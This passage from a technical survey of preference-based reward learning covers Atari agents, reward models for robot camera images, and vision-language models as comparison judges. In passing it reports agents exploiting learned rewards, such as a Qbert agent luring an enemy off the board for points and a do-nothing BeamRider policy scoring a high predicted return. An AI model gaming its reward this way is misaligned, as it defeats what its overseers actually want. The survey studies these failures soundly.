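Suppose that shooting an enemy is worth 20 points and delivering the divers is worth 600, as much as shooting 30 enemies. When the script compares a delivery with one hit, it picks the delivery, just as it would if the delivery were worth 21 points. The reward model can learn that the gap is larger only from comparisons with clips of intermediate value, such as those with two or three hits. If the agent can hit at most three enemies in a 25-step clip, the labels can show only that a delivery is worth more than three hits. Now suppose that a trip to the surface takes ten seconds, in which the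 agent could have hit 18 enemies. The trip earns more points than shooting would, but it may earn less of the learned reward.

The same limitation applies to any task with rare events that matter far more than common ones. Longer clips would help a little because they can include more of the small rewards.

### How much depends on the learning algorithm

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents without recorded demonstrations, which can be compared with the 2017 agents. The new agents used DQN, while the 2017 agents used A2C, which Ibarz and colleagues call A3C, the name of its parent algorithm. The scores are rounded.

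| Game | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

In BeamRider and Enduro, the choice of algorithm made far more difference than the number of labels. In Enduro, DQN scored 1,600 and A3C scored zero, while in BeamRider, A3C scored 10,000 and DQN at most 4,000. DQN's replay buffer may explain the Enduro result. If the agent passes a car by luck, DQN can train on that moment many times, whereas A2C uses it only once.

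The table doesn't completely isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two groups also regularised their reward models differently, and only the earlier group used an ensemble. But scores differ just as widely between algorithms when they all learn from the true reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* reports BeamRider scores ranging from 5,168 for Wayfarer to 33,864 for DreamerV3, with DQN at 6,045.

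A low score therefore doesn't show that the learned reward is bad. A fairer test is to compare it with the true reward under the same algorithm, but this can make the learned reward look too good if the algorithm scores poorly even with the true reward. In Seaquest, the 2017 agents scored about 1,200 points with the learned reward, close to A2C's score with the true reward. The gap between the two rewards became obvious with an algorithm that reached 12,400 points from the true reward.

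### Doing better than the demonstrations

In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which avoids imitating bad play by using recordings only to learn what distinguishes better play from worse. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs. The recordings came from an agent at successive stages of its training, and most of the play was poor.

The program cuts about 6,000 pairs of shorter pieces from these pairs, with each piece 50 to 100 observations long. It labels the piece from the higher-ranked recording as better. This label can easily be wrong, since the end of a bad game may look better than the start of a good one, so the program never takes the higher-ranked recording's piece from an earlier point in the game than the other piece. The reward model then trains on these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, and a policy trains on the finished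 reward without further questions.

In Breakout, higher-ranked recordings have fewer bricks left, so the predicted reward rises as bricks disappear. It can keep rising past the best recording's score of 32 points. In Space Invaders, the highest predicted reward went to a screen with all the aliens destroyed, which none of the recordings contained. The table shows the scores and those of an algorithm that imitates the same recordings.

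| Game | Best recording | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. Its most impressive score, on Qbert, is the least informative about the learned reward, because that reward predicted scores poorly and the agent happened to find a trick, repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. In Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze, the agent scored nothing.

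The scores are also somewhat inflated because Brown and colleagues trained three agents per game and reported the best one, which they could identify only by using the true reward.

Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 they count for Ibarz and colleagues. All 66 follow from one ranking of 12 recordings, which contains at most 29 bits of information because there are about 479 million possible orders. T-REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, scored higher than that of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, although it learned from much worse recordings. It scored lower in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. But a judge who ranks whole games has to watch far more than a 1.7-second clip of each. The recordings also came from an agent trained on the true reward, which nobody would have for a new task.

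Recordings of human beginners are a more realistic source of demonstrations. With 12 of these per game, still ranked by score, T-REX reached 6,869 points in Qbert, where the best beginner had 875, and 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best had 4,210. It also beat the best beginner in Space Invaders. It failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which require navigating a maze. T-REX does nothing to help the agent explore, so its score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge is unsurprising.

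T-REX also works for continuous control. It learned a reward from nine poor recordings of the hopper, in the best of which the robot travelled a distance of 3.7. With the learned reward, the robot travelled 15.1, close to the 15.9 it travelled with the true reward. The half-cheetah travelled 46.9 with its learned reward, nearly four times as far as in the best recording, but it travelled 199 with the true reward.

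### Many rewards instead of one

Very different rewards can explain a ranking of 12 recordings, and T-REX picks only one of them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, instead drew a large sample of the rewards that fit. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains an encoder that turns each observation $s$ into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. The encoder learns from the ranking and from several tasks that need no labels:

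- working out which action led from one screen to the next;
- predicting the next screen;
- estimating how much time lies between two screens;
- reconstructing the screen from the 64 numbers.

The program then freezes the encoder and looks for rewards of the form $w \cdot \phi(s)$. This is a weighted sum of features, as in the methods before 2017, but a network has learned the features. The total reward of a recording is

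$$\sum_s w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi, \qquad \Phi = \sum_s \phi(s)$$

The program computes $\Phi$ only once for each recording. It can then test any set of weights with 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and the Bradley-Terry formula. It starts with one set, proposes small random changes, and tends to accept those that make the ranking more probable. The sets it visits form the sample. Generating 100,000 sets took about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods had to train a new agent to test each candidate, which would take more than ten hours per candidate on an Atari game.

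Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 5,505 in BeamRider, 391 in Breakout, 488 in Enduro, 735 in Seaquest and 1,119 in Space Invaders. All five scores beat the best recording, and three beat T-REX. Agents trained on the single most probable reward did about as well in most games but scored only 135 in Enduro. In an earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), the encoder learned from the ranking alone, and agents trained on the most probable reward did not beat the best recording in Seaquest. In the later version they did, but only by 606 to 600.

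The sample can also be used to measure how uncertain a policy's value is. In BeamRider, a policy that never presses a button scores zero but survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Its average predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 for a policy that scored 2,587 in the game. But its predicted return varied widely across the sampled rewards. Under the worst 5 percent of them, it was −1,557 or less, compared with 31.5 or less for the policy that scored. Anyone who checked this pessimistic estimate would have rejected the policy that did nothing.

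Good behaviour can also get a low pessimistic estimate. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points but had a pessimistic estimate of −370, while a policy that never released the ball had an estimate of 1.0. No recorded game scored above 32 points, so the recordings were consistent with breaking the upper rows of bricks being bad. When Brown and colleagues added one game from each policy to the ranking, the estimates changed to 289 and −13.5 respectively. This correction depended on someone having watched what the two policies did.

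### Atari in recent work

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the 2017 Atari experiments as the primary reference for its subject, which now centres on language models. Researchers who still work on agents mostly test them on other tasks. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses simulated robots, an ant in a maze and Meta-World. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) includes the half-cheetah, the hopper, the acrobot, a simulated moon landing and a small grid maze. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers the moon landing, the hopper and the reacher. In most of these tasks, the agent receives a state vector instead of an image.

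*OPRIDE* tested its offline method on five Atari games, with 15 people who each compared 50 pairs of clips per game.

| Game | OPRIDE | Next best of four methods | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Breakout | 257 | 154 | 80 |
| Qbert | 13,535 | 8,294 | 7,483 |
| Seaquest | 3,478 | 2,941 | 2,538 |
| Asterix | 427 | 357 | 156 |

With only 750 comparisons per game, OPRIDE scored far higher in Breakout and Seaquest than the agents of 2017 and 2018, about the same as the best of them in Qbert, and slightly lower in Pong. OPRIDE isn't necessarily a better method, because an offline agent's score depends heavily on the quality of the recorded play. The Asterix scores are low. *Turning Sand to Gold* gives scores of 164.5 for random play and 7,536 for the average human, so Preference Transformer did no better than random play.

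Agents that learn from the game's score have improved. DreamerV3 scored 33,864 points in BeamRider, more than three times the score of any preference-trained agent above. Pong leaves little room for improvement because the maximum score is 21. Training a newer algorithm on BeamRider with 5,500 scripted labels would directly update the older results. If it still scored about 10,000 points, the learned reward would probably be the obstacle, but if it scored much more, the algorithm was probably the limit in 2017.

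## Image features for rewards in robot control

A reward model for camera images of a robot arm has more to learn about recognizing objects than one for Atari games before it can learn what the judge wants. An Atari game draws its ball with the same few pixels wherever the ball is, and its screen has no depth. In a camera image, an object shrinks as it moves away, looks different when it turns, and may disappear behind the gripper.

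### Why camera images are harder than Atari frames

Many robot tasks depend on small movements of small objects. Suppose a 64-by-64-pixel image covers 1.5 metres of a table, so that each pixel covers about 2.3 centimetres. In Meta-World's Sweep Into task, the arm must push a puck into a hole. According to Cao and colleagues' formulas, the true reward jumps to its maximum once the puck is within 5 centimetres (about two pixels) of the goal. In Button Press, the term for pressing reaches its maximum only when the button is within 5 millimetres (about a fifth of a pixel) of its final position.

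A single camera also does not measure depth. From the front, a hand 10 centimetres short of a block can look the same as a hand touching it. The arm often covers the object just as the robot grasps it, so the most important steps may be the hardest to see. Outside a simulator, shadows and colours change with the light. Cao and colleagues avoided these problems in their tests on a physical arm by tracking a marker on the block.

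Small differences matter more when actions are continuous. Moving a joystick left or right soon has an obvious effect on the screen, but two slightly different robot actions may produce images that differ by less than a pixel. The reward must still distinguish the better action for the agent to refine its movements.

The reward model therefore has to locate the hand, the object and the goal and track their motion, as well as learn what the judge prefers. Only the judge can supply the preferences, but the visual features could come from another source. This approach mostly failed on Atari but has worked better with robots.

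### Sharing the policy's encoder

An agent that acts on images already has to train an encoder for its own use, and the reward model can read the same features. Cao and colleagues did this in the image version of their residual reward models, which use comparisons to correct a prior reward. The camera supplies a 64-by-64 colour image $o$, and four convolutional layers turn it into 20,000 numbers, $f(o)$. The agent trains this encoder along with its policy, using an algorithm called DrQ-v2. The reward is

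$$\hat r = r_0 + r'\bigl(f(o), a, r_0\bigr)$$

where $r_0$ is the prior reward and $r'$ is the learned correction. The comparisons adjust only the weights of $r'$.

Each change to the encoder can change the reward, as with the shared weights that destabilised training on Atari. The features also depend on the reward, because the agent learns them while trying to maximise it. A poor reward can therefore lead to poor features, which make the reward harder to improve. The prior reward may help by giving the agent something useful to learn from the start.

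A prior reward is harder to write without the object's current position. The program's only inputs are the hand's position, the gripper's opening, the object's starting position and the goal's position. Cao and colleagues wrote a penalty of −1 for leaving a 20-centimetre-wide corridor that runs from the hand's starting point to the object's and on to the goal. For Button Press, GPT-5 wrote a reward that rises from −1 at the hand's starting point to 1 at the goal. Its reward for Sweep Into gives 90 percent of the weight to reaching the puck's starting position and 10 percent to reaching the goal, so an agent trained on this reward alone gains little by moving the puck.

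Agents trained on either prior alone had success rates near zero on both tasks. Adding the learned correction let agents solve both tasks, with 5,000 scripted labels for Button Press and 10,000 for Sweep Into. The prior learned from demonstrations gave the best results, close to those of an agent trained on the true reward, but it also came with an encoder that the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had already trained.

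To check how much the encoder helped, Cao and colleagues gave it to the other methods too. The agents with the penalty and the GPT-5 prior improved and overtook the one with the imitation prior, although that one still learned faster. PEBBLE, which has no prior reward, still did badly, especially on Sweep Into. Better features were therefore not enough on their own, and the agent also needed a reward that led it towards useful behaviour, so that its clips were worth comparing.

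### Starting from photographs

A network trained on photographs already detects edges, textures and shapes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* starts from ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The researchers tested it on Visual D4RL, a dataset of image recordings of simulated robots.

The program first trains the whole network on 150 comparisons, using each about 320 times. It then freezes the encoder, which turns each image into 512 features. Later comparisons change only the head, a smaller network that turns these features into a reward.

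To choose useful questions, the program has to know what the answers so far leave undecided. Instead of training an ensemble to measure this uncertainty, the subspace method keeps one network and a probability distribution over its weights. The head has 197,377 weights and constants, so a table of how their uncertainties are related would have about 39 billion entries. The method avoids this by allowing the weights to change only in 500 directions:

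$$\theta = \theta_* + A z$$

Here $\theta_*$ holds the weights after the initial training, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $z$ is a list of 500 numbers, so the table for $z$ has only 250,000 entries. This restriction works if some combination of the 500 directions leads to a good reward, which is plausible because neural networks usually have far more weights than a task requires.

An extended Kalman filter then updates the distribution over $z$ after each answer. Engineers use such filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here, $z$ takes the place of the object's position and each answer is a measurement. If $z$ were a single number with estimate $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, the update would be

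$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - p), \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma H}{H^2\Sigma + V}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first clip, and $y$ is 1 if the judge does and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with $z$, and $V$ is the variance of the noise in the answers.

Suppose $\Sigma$ and $V$ are both 0.07, $p$ is 0.5 and $H$ is 1. Then $K$ is 0.5, so if the judge picks the first clip, the estimate rises by 0.25 and its variance falls by half. If $p$ were 0.99 instead, $H$ would be about 0.04. The expected answer would then raise the estimate by only 0.0004, and the opposite answer would lower it by 0.04. An accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair therefore changes the estimate very little.

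The program samples $z$ 100 times to get 100 reward heads, then searches for a question on which the heads are individually confident but disagree. If all of them predict 0.5, the answer gives no information about which head is right. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the answer gives about 0.53 bits of information about the reward.

Images require a further simplification because the computation the filter needs grows with the cube of the observation's size. Ten colour images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 211,680 numbers. The program averages the encoder's features over the clip, which leaves 512 numbers but discards the order of events.

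On three image tasks, the filter predicted held-out comparisons about as well as an ensemble and better than dropout, which the researchers used to get several reward models from one network. Choosing questions by information gain helped on average, but the benefit varied between tasks.

The filter had a clearer advantage with state vectors. In one experiment with five reward models per method, its typical predicted probability for the correct label was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the ensemble and 0.46 for dropout. With 100 models per method, the filter's was 0.77 and the ensemble's was 0.73. The filter was also about five times faster than a five-network ensemble in the main state-vector experiments, because it trains only on the latest answer. But policies trained on the learned rewards in state-vector tasks performed similarly across all the methods. The researchers didn't train policies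 on the image rewards, so better predictions from images may not lead to better policies either.

### Predicting what happens next

The agent's own experience shows what each action leads to, without any labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, use this experience to train features for the reward. They suspect that people judge outcomes more than individual actions, so features that predict outcomes should help the reward model generalise. Their method, REED, adds these steps to PEBBLE:

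- One encoder turns the state or image into features, and another does the same for the action. A further network combines the two into a list of numbers, $z(s,a)$.
- A simple layer predicts the features of the next state from $z(s,a)$. The program trains this prediction on all the steps in the replay buffer before each round of questions.
- A linear layer turns $z(s,a)$ into a reward, and the program fits this reward to the comparisons.

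The encoder can solve the prediction task without learning anything by giving every state the same features, which makes the next state's features perfectly predictable. Metcalf and colleagues tried two versions of the task. The distillation version trains only for similarity between the predicted and actual features, and on Meta-World state vectors it often collapsed into this trivial solution. The contrastive version trains the model to pick the real next state from a batch of candidates. With 100 candidates and identical features, it would be right only 1 percent of the time, so training favors features that keep states distinct.

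The collapse didn't occur with images. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the collapse to observations that are too similar. The average similarity in the Meta-World replay buffer was 0.9 for state vectors and 0.7 for images, on a scale where 1 means that two observations are proportional.

The table shows results from state vectors with scripted labels, averaged over ten runs and given as a percentage of the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

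| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 50 | 21 | 47 | 66 | 62 |
| Walker walk | 500 | 74 | 78 | 86 | 90 |
| Quadruped walk | 50 | 38 | 48 | 65 | 31 |
| Quadruped walk | 500 | 56 | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| Cheetah run | 50 | 35 | 55 | 63 | 70 |
| Cheetah run | 500 | 86 | 56 | 88 | 94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 37 | 40 | collapsed | 49 |
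| Button Press | 10,000 | 66 | 68 | collapsed | 65 |

The paper's claim that REED with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 is only roughly true. REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on the four-legged robot, but fell short of it by 8 points on the walker and 16 on the cheetah. The abstract also gives 83 percent for the four-legged robot with 50 labels, but in the paper's results table that score belongs to a competing method, Meta-Reward-Net. Still, when both methods used 50 labels, at least one version of REED beat PEBBLE by a large margin on all three robots.

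Metcalf and colleagues used 50-by-50-pixel images, in colour for the Control Suite and in grey for Meta-World. With a tenth as many labels, REED beat PEBBLE on all the Control Suite tasks they tested. In one case, the contrastive version of REED reached 53 percent with 50 labels, while PEBBLE reached 36 percent with 500. On Meta-World, REED matched PEBBLE with a quarter as many labels.

To check whether any extra training task would have worked as well, they trained another reward model to handle altered versions of the same images. With 50 labels on the walker, this raised PEBBLE's score only from 5.5 to 5.6 percent. REED did better at every number of labels, which suggests that its improvement came from learning the effects of actions.

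Training the features for prediction can also interfere with learning from the comparisons. On Sweep Into, Metcalf and colleagues trained on the prediction task only at every fifth update of the reward model, because doing so more often made the model worse at predicting the judge's choices.

### Using comparisons to shape the features

Features that predict the next image may include movements that the judge doesn't care about. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that picks up a bag of chips. A user wants it to hold the bag by the edges, but the robot often squeezes the middle, which could crush the chips. Both grasps lift the bag, so a reward based only on progress towards lifting it would score them equally.

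Their method, RAPL, uses human feedback only to adapt a pretrained encoder to what the user cares about. The user ranks three videos $i$, $j$ and $k$ from best to worst. The method takes this to mean that $j$ is more similar to $i$ than $k$ is, and trains the encoder to agree. If $d$ is the distance between two videos according to the encoder's features, the probability of this ordering is

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

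If $j$ is at distance 1 from $i$ and $k$ is at distance 3, the probability is 0.88. Training increases this probability by moving $j$ closer to $i$ or $k$ further away. If the user likes a grasp on the left edge as much as one on the right, the encoder can learn to ignore the difference between them while separating both from a grasp in the middle.

The distance comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Suppose each frame has a single feature, with values of 0 and 1 in the first video and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. Matching the frames in order gives a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while matching 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 0.9 gives only 0.2. This tolerates differences in timing, but the distance can fail to reflect the order of events unless the frames themselves show it.

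Once the encoder is ready, the program matches the robot's video to a video of preferred behaviour. Frames that match more closely receive a higher reward, so the program doesn't have to train a separate reward network on the judge's rankings. However, the method needs an example of good behaviour, and the robot can't earn a higher reward by improving on it.

The first experiments, reported in *What Matters to You?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, were in simulation. An ordinary preference-trained reward model was competitive with RAPL in a toy environment called X-Magical, but RAPL did better in a more realistic simulation of a robot arm, where both learned from the same 150 rankings of three videos. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so 150 rankings provide more information than 150 of the single comparisons counted as labels for PEBBLE. Tian and colleagues also found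 that an encoder trained on videos of one robot could provide a reward for a robot with a different body.

They then adapted policies on a physical arm that had to pick up the chip bag, pick up a cup and put a fork in a bowl. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, a person could make 200 pairwise comparisons in simulation in 10 to 17 minutes, so running the robot presumably took most of the day. With RAPL, they learned a reward from only 20 human rankings and used it to label many more videos automatically. They then used direct preference optimization, which, like Hejna and colleagues' method, adjusts the policy directly from comparisons.

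Tian and colleagues report that this required only a fifth as much human data. However, the automatic labels contain no new information about the user. If the encoder learns the wrong features from 20 rankings, the extra labels will contain the same error.

### The cost of images on the same task

Some of these studies used both state vectors and images. The percentages in the table are again relative to the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

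| Study | Task and method | State vectors | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walker walk, PEBBLE, 50 labels | 21% | 5.5% |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Cheetah run, contrastive REED, 500 labels | 94% | No reasonable policy |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Sweep Into, contrastive REED, 10,000 labels | 47% | No reasonable policy |
| Cao and colleagues | Button Press, imitation prior, 5,000 labels | 50 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations |
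| Cao and colleagues | Sweep Into, imitation prior, 10,000 labels | 50 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Initial training of the reward model | 8 comparisons | 150 comparisons |

The judge makes 150 comparisons with images and 8 with state vectors, but watches only about four times as much footage with images. Each comparison shows two clips, which are 10 steps long with images and 50 with state vectors, for totals of 3,000 and 800 steps. However, the filter also worked from state vectors without any initial comparisons.

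Results on the Sweep Into task show that how comparisons are used can matter more than how many there are. With 10,000 labels, REED failed to learn a useful reward from images, while Cao and colleagues' agents solved the task with a prior reward. The conditions weren't equal, since Cao and colleagues used clips that were twice as long and images that were larger and in colour. Their program also had access to the positions of the hand and the goal. But their PEBBLE agent had the same number of labels and still did badly, which points to the prior reward as the main advantage.

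Hejna and colleagues' two-stage method did better from images than from state vectors, perhaps because the images were randomly shifted, but it had at least 10,000 comparisons. In Metcalf and colleagues' tests on the walker, altering the images multiplied PEBBLE's return by 4.2 with 1,000 labels but made almost no difference with 50. Altered images may therefore help a reward model only once it has enough comparisons to learn which image features matter.

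## Vision-language models as substitutes for human judges

Better image features reduce the number of comparisons a person has to make. Another option is to leave the comparisons to a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures. The person then only has to describe the goal in a sentence.

### From a sentence to a reward

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, tested this idea on seven simulated tasks. For one of them, the sentence describing the goal is "to open the drawer". The program picks two random images from the agent's experience and sends them to the model with three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt includes the model's answers and asks for a label of 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second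 is, or −1 if there is no clear difference. If the drawer is shut in the first image and half open in the second, the correct label is 1. The program discards pairs labeled −1.

A convolutional reward model is trained on the remaining labels to give each image a reward. Each clip is a single image, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares two rewards instead of two sums of rewards.

The rest of the method is PEBBLE, including the relabelling of stored experience. The policy receives state vectors, so only the judge and the reward model process images. The table compares the results with those from scripted labels, over five runs per task.

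| Task | Written goal, shortened | Maximum labels | Compared with scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance the pole upright | 10,000 | Level |
| Open Drawer | Open the drawer | 20,000 | Level |
| Soccer | Move the ball into the goal | 20,000 | Level |
| Sweep Into | Minimise the distance from cube to hole | 20,000 | Better |
| Straighten Rope | Straighten the rope | 12,000 | Level |
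| Pass Water | Move the container to the circle, spilling little | 12,000 | Level |
| Fold Cloth | Fold the cloth diagonally | 500 | Worse |

The researchers used Gemini-Pro as the judge on every task except Fold Cloth, where it did badly and they used GPT-4V instead. They suspect that the gain on Sweep Into came from a flaw in the true reward, which also gives credit for grasping the cube even though the robot can push it instead.

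Asking the vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1 worked worse on every task than asking it to compare two images. On Open Drawer, most scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. A comparison can still show which of two nearly closed drawers is further open.

Wang and colleagues also made the Meta-World tasks easier to judge by starting the gripper near the object, centring the object in the camera view and making the robot transparent. With a physical robot, software would have to edit the arm out of each image.

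### What a single image leaves out

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, also compare single images, because they consider models less reliable at judging several images or a video in complex scenes. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, send the model the first, middle and last frame of each clip, because sending 30 frames makes each query much slower.

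Comparing single images also removes the need to infer which step of a clip led to the judge's preference. But each label covers very little behaviour, and in the 2017 robot experiments, comparing single steps worked much worse than comparing clips with the same number of labels.

Some goals can't be expressed this way. A photograph of a running robot doesn't show whether it is moving at 1 metre per second or 5, or whether its movement is smooth or jerky. A hopper halfway through a backflip may look just like one halfway through a forward flip. If a robot has to open a drawer, take something out and close it again, the closed drawer can look the same before and after. Three frames can show direction and some of the order, but not what happens between them.

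Chen and colleagues use RingWorld, where an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop, to demonstrate the problem. If each position has a fixed reward and moving clockwise always counts as progress, the reward must increase from 12 o'clock to 3, from 3 to 6, from 6 to 9, and from 9 back to 12. No fixed rewards can meet all four conditions, and an agent trained with a fixed reward for each position failed.

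Their remedy is a second network that compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. The relative reward is 1 if the network rates the current image as better with a probability above 0.52 whichever image comes first, −1 if it rates the earlier image as better by the same test, and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward is the average of this relative reward and the usual reward for a single image. Both networks learn from the same labels. The relative reward alone was enough to solve RingWorld.

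With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, this method and RL-VLM-F both succeeded every time on six of the seven tasks above (all except Fold Cloth), but their success rates differed on four tasks in the video game Minecraft. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Handwritten reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99 | 53 | 85 |
| Milk a cow | 38 | 50 | 95 |
| Shear a sheep | 67 | 47 | 70 |
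| Hunt a cow | 58 | 29 | 52 |

The improvement over RL-VLM-F is consistent, but each result comes from three runs with five test episodes each, measured at the best point in training.

### How often the labels are right

Chen and colleagues also tested the judges directly, with 100 pairs of images per task. In half of the pairs, the second image was closer to the goal, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows percent accuracy when the model was prompted to give the label immediately and when it was prompted to describe the images first.

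| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | Gemini 2.0 Flash, description first | GPT-4.1 nano, description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 91 | 91 | 66 |
| Straighten Rope | 82 | 84 | 81 |
| Pass Water | 58 | 70 | 65 |
| Soccer | 73 | 87 | 60 |
| Sweep Into | 87 | 87 | 81 |
| Open Drawer | 84 | 84 | 65 |
| Fight a spider | 82 | 62 | 64 |
| Milk a cow | 78 | 76 | 62 |
| Shear a sheep | 80 | 77 | 66 |
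| Hunt a cow | 76 | 76 | 66 |

The researchers trained their agents with the direct prompt. Its labels on Pass Water were right only 58 percent of the time, yet the agents always succeeded. This is possible if the errors are random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, random errors only shrink the learned difference in reward, from 1.66 at 84 percent accuracy to 0.32 at 58 percent. With enough labels, the better image still gets the higher reward. Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse the order. For example, CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a caption, was right on only 7 percent of the drawer pairs.

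Müller and Kudenko (2026) found in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that small models that run on a single graphics card made many more mistakes. They took 100 images per task from expert runs and tested every pair in both orders.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Chose the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | 59% | 81% |
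| Open a window | Ovis2 | 55% | 94% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 48% | 93% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 49% | 89% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 75% | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 70% | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 60% | 56% |

Ovis2 mostly picked whichever image came second. Since the program randomizes the order of the images in each pair, this bias favours neither image on average, but it makes most of the labels uninformative.

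The 84 percent for drawers in one study and 48 percent in the other reflect the pairs being compared as well as the models, because accuracy depends heavily on the pairs. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the difference in progress between the images. *PRIMT* (2025) also found, in 200 pairs of clips from a button-pressing task, that accuracy generally rose as the clips became easier to tell apart by eye. Its method adds a language model, which better tracks how events unfold over time.

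All these figures measure agreement with the true reward or with progress towards the goal, not agreement with people. They may also be out of date, because the best judge in the tables, Gemini 2.0 Flash, dates from December 2024.

### Training on wrong labels

Training can limit the damage from wrong labels by giving less influence to labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability, as Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers does. The mean absolute error does this by replacing the cross-entropy loss with $1-P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the given label. If the model scores the rejected image 5 higher than the preferred one, the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is only 0.007, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy.

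*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a model rate behaviours, for example on three levels, instead of comparing them. Of its changes to an earlier rating method, switching to an absolute error loss helped most. But Müller and Kudenko found that this loss didn't help when learning from comparisons made by Ovis2, possibly because the model's errors came mainly from a bias toward the second image.

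Their own method limits what wrong labels can do. It requires a programmed reward for success and uses the model's labels only to guide exploration. The learned score becomes a potential $\Phi(s)$ between 0 and 0.9, and the agent receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for the first and last potentials. If the last is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Wrong labels can therefore slow learning down, but they can't change which policy is best.

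Müller and Kudenko checked this on the door task by replacing the model with a script that gave labels of fixed accuracy. Labels that were at least 60 percent accurate clearly sped up learning, and agents still learned the task when every label was wrong. By contrast, adding the learned reward directly to the success reward interfered with learning on three tasks. The guarantee requires someone to program a test for success, and the model no longer determines the goal.

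### Policies without a reward model

Luu and colleagues train a policy without a reward model. They collect 10,000 labels from Gemini on a fixed set of recordings and apply contrastive preference learning, the method of Hejna and colleagues. They leave out ties and use dropout to make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels. The table shows success rates in percent over four runs.

| Task | Imitation | RL-VLM-F | Gemini labels, no reward model | Scripted labels, no reward model |
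|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 62 | 67 | 85 | 87 |
| Sweep Into | 49 | 65 | 66 | 84 |
| Plate Slide | 39 | 49 | 59 | 57 |
| Door Open | 58 | 65 | 71 | 85 |
| Average | 52 | 62 | 70 | 78 |

Imitation does not use the labels, so it serves as a baseline for measuring how much each kind of label helps. On average, Gemini's labels added 18 percentage points to this baseline, and the script's labels added 26. On Sweep Into, Gemini's labels provided less than half of the possible gain.

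### Ranking several images at once

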